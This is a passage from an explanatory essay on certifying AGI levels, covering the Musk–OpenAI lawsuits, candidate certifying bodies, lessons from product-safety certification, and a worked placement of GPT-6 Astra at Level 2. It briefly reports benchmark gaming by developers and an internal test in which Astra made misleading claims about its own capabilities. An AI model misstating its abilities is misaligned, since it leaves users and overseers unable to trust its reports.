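The lawyers' argument about conflicts of interest was better. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, then reinstated him within days under pressure from investors and staff, and most of its members left. The lawyers argued that the new board was too close to Microsoft and would always have a reason to delay declaring AGI, since a declaration would end Microsoft's licence to the newest technology. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The two suspicions are compatible, because a board's incentive depends on whether its members favour OpenAI's independence or Microsoft's investment, but in both cases an interested party was deciding a question that affected the others.

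Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 without giving a reason, and Euronews (2024) noted that he could refile it. That August he sued in federal court. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024) reproduces the new complaint's section on the licence. Musk first asked the court to declare the licence void. If the court upheld it, he wanted a ruling that GPT-4, two of its successors and OpenAI's next models were AGI. OpenAI and the other defendants denied that they were.

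The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, and the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict covered claims of breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting by Microsoft, according to Local News Matters. None of these claims depended on whether a model was AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

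Neither suit therefore produced a ruling on whether GPT-4 was AGI. Even a ruling in Musk's favour would have settled only what "AGI" meant in one licence. Unlike the other candidates, courts can make companies hand over evidence. The public learned the wording of the 2019 contract because it was an exhibit at the trial.

### Who else could do it

Other bodies have each done part of the work. The table gives one example of each.

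| Body | What it did | Access to systems | Interests | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark keeper | ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses | Through the developer's servers | Needs its tests to stay relevant | Can leave a result off its leaderboard |
| Scholarly society | The AGI Society assessed a claim of AGI by Nvidia's chief executive | Whatever developers publish or sell | Members' careers and theories | None |
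| Government institute | The UK and US institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024 | Early access, with the developer's agreement | Government policy | Could not block the release |
| Standards body | ISO and IEC published a definition of general AI in 2022 | None needed | Members include companies that sell AI | None, unless a law or contract adopts the standard |
| Forecasting site | Metaculus set four conditions for "weakly general AI" in 2020 | Public evidence | Needs questions it can settle | Awards points to forecasters |

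The government institutes had the best access of these five, but they were not trying to assign a general level. They tested Claude's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and how well its safeguards resisted misuse. Governments have good reasons to test for dangerous abilities, which a model can have without being general.

The ISO and IEC standard defines general AI as a system that handles a broad range of tasks with satisfactory performance, but it includes no measurements. A buyer and a seller could accept that definition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it.

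A Metaculus question set more precise conditions, including a score on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, by a system trained on fewer than ten such exams. But developers rarely disclose their training data, so the people who settle the question would have trouble checking how many exams a system was trained on.

The OECD's expert panel came closest to both defining levels and measuring AI against them, but it rated the field as a whole rather than any one product.

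Huxiu complains that the best-known definitions of AGI all come from people who are trying to build it, so they set the standard for judging their own work. It also grants that they know the technology best. This conflict of interest is less serious for a definition than for a measurement, because anyone can read a published definition and object to it, while outsiders can't easily see how a company ran a private test.

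### What product safety does differently

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use certified versions of many kinds of electrical equipment, but it doesn't test the equipment itself. It recognises private laboratories, which must be independent of the manufacturers whose products they certify. The laboratories test products against published standards, mostly written by committees that include manufacturers, users and safety officials. They also inspect factories afterwards and can withdraw their certification mark. Separate bodies therefore write the safety standards, test products against them and require employers to use certified equipment.

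The separation is incomplete. Manufacturers pay the laboratories, and the nonprofit that writes UL's standards owned the testing company UL Solutions when it went public in 2024. The system still works tolerably well, partly because a laboratory that certifies dangerous products can lose its recognition.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways:

- A safety standard aims to prevent known harms, such as electric shock. Nobody gets a shock from an AI system on the wrong level, so there is no comparable way to discover that a certificate was mistaken.
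- A manufacturer can read the whole safety test in advance and still has to build a safe kettle. An AI developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them.
- A laboratory can buy a kettle and take it apart. Testers usually reach a leading AI model through its developer's servers, and the developer can change the model overnight.
- An employer needs certified equipment to comply with the law. No company needs an AGI certificate to sell its product, so a developer who expects a low level can simply decline the test.

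The levels of driving automation, on which Morris and colleagues modelled their AI levels, are a closer match. SAE International, the engineering society that publishes them, does not certify cars. A manufacturer states the level it designed a feature for, and regulators decide separately whether to allow it on the road. Germany's transport authority approved a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz in 2021 after checking it against a United Nations regulation written for such systems. The approval depended on detailed requirements, such as how the car hands control back to the driver, while the level gave people a common vocabulary.

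### Minimum conditions for a credible certificate

Before testing, the certifier should publish its criteria: the definition of the level, the task categories, the human baseline and the aggregation rule. It should keep the individual questions private and arrange the independent audit that Burnell and colleagues recommend.

The certifier, not the developer, should choose which version of a system to test. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. That version was tuned for conversation and differed from the one Meta released to the public. A certifier could avoid this problem by testing the system through an ordinary paid customer account and comparing the results with those from any version the developer supplies.

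The certifier should also disclose who pays for its work and what they get in return. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test built by Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Nothing suggests that the score was false, but readers should have been able to take the relationship into account.

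Independent testing can be affordable without a developer's money. If 300 people each spent ten hours on a battery of tests, at the roughly $85 an hour that ARC Prize paid its participants, the human baseline would cost about $255,000. That is a lot for a scholarly society but very little compared with a $35 billion contract, so the parties to such a contract could split the bill equally and let a third party choose the testers.

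Developers need a way to appeal, because testers make mistakes. ARC Prize, for example, added a second score after OpenAI objected to its harness. But an appeal process that only developers use will be biased, since they will contest levels that are too low and accept levels that are too high. Suppose a certifier rates ten systems too high and ten too low. If developers successfully appeal all the low ratings, the ten remaining errors will all be in their favour. Customers and competitors should therefore be able to appeal too. Someone other than the original testers should hear each appeal and have confidential access to the disputed test questions.

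Finally, a certificate should expire. Commercial systems change often, so a certificate should lapse when the developer replaces the model or alters the harness in a way that could affect the result. It also needs a fixed expiry date because test questions leak and criteria improve. A finding that a system has *not* reached a level should expire especially soon if better software could change the result.

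### Whether anyone should certify a single level

The certificate might still be a bad idea even if all these conditions were met. Once a licence or an investment depends on a threshold, each side has a reason to argue about the definition, train for the test or hide evidence. The reported dispute over OpenAI's "Five Levels" paper suggests that this can happen before any testing. The Decoder points out that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as benchmark hacking, and Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", while billions of dollars for their companies depended on it.

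Most users also can't learn from a general level whether a system can do the particular job they need. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether it can summarise patients' records safely. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of general abilities are no substitute for testing a system in the work it will do. They add that its behaviour depends on its propensities as well as its abilities, such as its willingness to take risks. Two systems could therefore earn the same certificate even though one asks before deleting a file and the other doesn't.

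Regulators can often attach consequences to something easier to check than a capability level. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and developers of such models have extra duties. A developer can count operations without deciding what general intelligence is, although the count is only a rough guide to what a model can do and becomes less reliable as training gets more efficient.

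If no one certifies levels, people will still announce that AGI has or hasn't arrived, and without an independent assessment the companies with the largest audiences will have the most influence over what the public believes. That is a good argument for independent testing, but testers can publish a capability profile and let readers apply their own definitions. An official verdict is worthwhile only when a law or contract cannot work without one.

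If an agreement ties consequences to a capability level, its drafters should name the tester, the configuration and the aggregation rule, and should set a date on which the consequences take effect even if no one has certified the level. The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI included such a date for Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods, which would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. A deadlocked panel can then delay the outcome only until that date.

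## A worked placement of one 2026 model

Enough is publicly known about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, to attempt to place it on the Levels of AGI ladder. The placement below uses results that were public by the end of September.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published on 10 September, assessed Astra against more than a dozen tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed since 1950. They include Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, Atari games, robot control and driverless cars. The report's starting point is that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

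Its main table gives each test's name, what it evaluates and what is known about Astra. The table lists "Prior GPT evidence", meaning evidence from OpenAI's earlier models, for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. ARC-AGI-3 is the only proposed test for which the report quotes a score for Astra itself.

Results from earlier models are still useful evidence. In OpenAI's launch tables, Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every capability test with results for both. But OpenAI chose those tests, and a new model can get worse at something its developer doesn't measure, so an earlier model's result is best treated as a provisional minimum for Astra. The missing results for robots and cars don't matter because the ladder leaves out physical tasks.

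The report also includes the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet. On the day of the launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them, according to a post quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Astra has since produced partial evidence on two. The tenth task is to turn proofs in general into a form a computer can check, and Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof. It also learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, but those are much simpler than most video games.

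### What the published scores measure

| Test | What it measures | Astra's score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | None usable |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 96.0% | An average for specialists, on a wider set of questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-written questions in many academic subjects | 57.2% | None usable |
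| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computing tasks done by typing commands | 57.9% | None usable |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | None usable |
| AutomationBench | Professional work, by OpenAI's classification | 41.4% | None usable |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out the rules of new puzzle games | 99.9%, or 62.7% with the Standard harness | The median person who finished each level |

OpenAI's tables compare Astra only with other AI models, so most of these percentages can't be converted into percentiles. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench was more than twice Sol's 18.1%. Astra is better than most office workers if a typical one would score 30%, but far worse if a typical one would score 90%. Humanity's Last Exam covers so many subjects that no single person would do well on all of it, so Astra's 57.2% could be far above any individual's score and still below what specialists would score in their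 own subjects.

GPQA comes closer to providing a usable baseline. In the 2023 paper that introduced it, people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant subject answered 65% of the questions correctly. Astra's 96.0% is well above that, but an average doesn't show how many specialists would have scored higher than Astra. Astra's score is also for the Diamond set, which is only part of the original test.

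Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0 is not comparable to the human score of about 72% on the original 2024 version, even though the two are almost the same. Version 2.0 has different tasks, and OpenAI used only those that work offline and gave partial credit for unfinished ones.

These scores also don't describe a single configuration. OpenAI reports the best result on each test across all levels of reasoning effort, so one score may come from high effort and another from maximum. It ran the tests in its research environment or through its developer service, and says ChatGPT may give slightly different results.

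Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, an independent composite score. This is the same as Sol's score and five points below Claude Fable 5.1's. The index is useful for choosing between models, but it can't settle Astra's capability level because it has no human scale. It also doesn't show large changes in particular abilities, such as Astra's gain of nearly 15 points over Sol on FrontierMath.

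### A range of levels for each ability

With so few human baselines, a tester can only judge the lowest and highest level that the evidence allows for each ability. The table below covers ten abilities, including two that are named in the ladder's definition. It lists learning new skills as "learning over weeks" and knowing when to ask for help as "knowing its own limits".

| Ability | Main evidence | Lowest level | Highest level |
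|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath; new results on prime numbers | 4 | 5 |
| Academic knowledge | GPQA; Humanity's Last Exam | 2 | 4 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench; 88.0% at reverse engineering on the first attempt | 2 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | ARC-AGI-3 | 2 | 4 |
| Writing | Earlier models only | 2 | 4 |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Professional work | AutomationBench | 1 | 3 |
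| Knowing its own limits | An internal OpenAI test | 1 | 3 |
| Dealing with people | None | 1 | 3 |
| Learning over weeks | None | Below 1 | 2 |

The ranges are judgements, and another rater could reasonably move several of them by a level. The evidence is strongest for mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186. One such result can't show that Astra is at Level 5, which requires a system to outperform every person at mathematics generally.

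The minimum for writing is Competent, because Morris and colleagues gave much weaker chatbots that rating for short essays in 2023. The minimum for professional work stays at Level 1 because the earlier evidence is mixed. GPT-5.2 did well on GDPval but very badly on the Remote Labor Index.

On the internal test of self-knowledge, Astra made misleading claims about its capabilities 4.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for Sol. This is an improvement, but nobody has reported how often people overstate what they can do in the same situations.

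Astra's largest gap is in learning over weeks. It scored 96.3% at finding details in inputs of roughly half a million to a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and OpenAI has added an experimental feature to Codex that lets it keep notes and search its earlier work. Both abilities could help Astra learn a job, but neither is evidence that it improves with practice, as an unskilled person usually does. Astra may therefore fall short even of Level 1 here. The ladder has no level for an AI system that does worse than an unskilled person, since Level 0 is for things that are not AI.

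### The level under each rule

| Share of abilities that must reach the level | Lowest placement | Highest placement |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Level 1, Emerging | Level 3, Expert |
| At least 90% | Level 1, Emerging | Level 3, Expert |
| All (floor rule) | Below Level 1 | Level 2, Competent |

On the sceptical reading, five of the ten abilities reach Level 2, one short of a majority. On the generous reading, nine reach Level 3 but only five reach Level 4.

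Within that range, Level 2 is the most likely placement under the majority rule, because Astra needs to match the median skilled adult in only one more ability. If each of the four abilities with a range of 1 to 3 independently had a 30% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Abilities tend to be correlated, which would lower that figure somewhat, but 30% is probably too low for operating a computer. Level 3 would require at least six abilities to reach the 90th percentile, and only mathematics clearly does.

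Using the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 would lower the minimum for unfamiliar puzzles to Level 1, but the placements in the table would stay the same. If coding were split into software engineering and cybersecurity, and both kept its range of 2 to 4, six of eleven abilities would reach Level 2 on the sceptical reading and Level 4 on the generous one. This would raise the range under the majority rule from Levels 1–3 to Levels 2–4 without any change in Astra itself.

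### The most useful missing measurement

GDPval would suit the ladder because its judges compare the AI's work directly with a professional's, and a system at the median should win about half of these comparisons. However, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, even though its own definition of AGI is about economically valuable work (EconoTimes, 2026).

If Astra did better than that and did well on work that isn't mainly documents, its minimum for professional work would rise to Level 2, and the range under the majority rule would narrow to Levels 2–3. A poor result would leave the range unchanged.

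A test of learning over weeks would be more informative, because any result would narrow at least one of the ranges. A tester could give Astra and a group of new employees the same unfamiliar job for a month, with the same corrections from a manager, and compare their progress.

| Astra's result for learning | Majority rule | Floor rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than an unskilled person | Levels 1–3, unchanged | Below Level 1 |
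| Level 1 | Levels 1–3, unchanged | Level 1 |
| Level 2 | Levels 2–3 | Levels 1–2 |

The same test would also produce evidence about professional work and, if the job involved customers or colleagues, about dealing with people. Its main drawback is that OpenAI might replace the model before the month was over.

### How the public verdicts compare

People who disagreed about Astra in September mostly cited the same few results but applied different standards.

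| Source | Verdict on Astra | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | "For me personally, I do think we're there" | None specified |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "AGI has arrived" | None specified |
| ARC Prize | Real progress, but no claim that it is AGI | Can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | Sceptical | Matches all human cognitive capabilities |
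| Forrester, a research company | AGI, but "barely competent" | Its own criteria from August 2025 |

Brockman's view was personal. OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes Brockman describing AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing." Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, discussed the launch alongside the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The launch scores can't show that Astra meets that definition because they don't include a result for economically valuable work.

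The technology magazine Information Age reports that Brockman emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer, often at superhuman speed. Speed is an advantage, but without a human baseline for OSWorld 2.0, it is unclear how well skilled people would do the same tasks.

Huang's statement adds no evidence about Astra, because Huang gave no definition and Nvidia sells chips to AI companies. Marcus criticized the lack of a definition within hours. Three days before Huang's post, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus had called the model impressive but its success on ARC-AGI-3 "not ... proof of AGI". Marcus's main open question was how robustly Astra would model new situations outside such tests.

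ARC Prize's standard is much stricter than a majority rule, because it requires a system that can learn *any* skill a person can. The standard also requires efficiency, and Astra met that requirement within the games, using 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. But ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn.

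Walsh applied something close to a floor rule. He told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if there weren't trivial things an eight-year-old could do that Astra could not. A single confirmed example would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but it would not affect a placement based on most tasks. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney rejected the question as posed, saying that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against.

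Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* gives the most explicit favourable verdict. Forrester had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools, and predicted that it would arrive in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. Forrester judged Astra good at building tools, able to learn within one session and weak at collaborating, and concluded that the first stage had arrived.

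Forrester published its criteria 13 months earlier, which protects it from the charge of changing them to suit the result. But the criteria are undemanding. The first stage requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain" under close supervision, which describes a narrow system on the Levels of AGI ladder. Forrester's "competent" therefore doesn't mean the same thing as Competent on that ladder, which requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.

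Forrester also combined results from different configurations. It mentioned the 62.7% score alongside Astra's writing of its own software libraries during the ARC-AGI-3 games, but Astra wrote those libraries in the PRO-LONG harness and got the score in a different one. Forrester's first stage also includes carrying out related tasks over several days, and Forrester gave no evidence that Astra can do this.

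### The placement statement

This placement doesn't carry over to Astra's successor, for which OpenAI published a safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November.

GPT-6 Astra is provisionally at Level 2, Competent AGI, on the Levels of AGI ladder, though the evidence is consistent with Levels 1 to 3. The placement covers Astra at the best reported reasoning effort, with the harnesses used in its published tests, including the Provider Adapter for ARC-AGI-3. The battery covers ten non-physical abilities. Seven have scores, mostly from OpenAI. The intended baseline is adults skilled at each task, but only ARC-AGI-3 provides a direct human comparison, so the levels are judgements. To be placed at a level, a model must reach it on more than half of the abilities. Under a floor rule, Astra would be at Level 2 at most and possibly below Level 1, because its learning over weeks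 is untested. The placement uses evidence to 30 September 2026 and is void if OpenAI changes the model.
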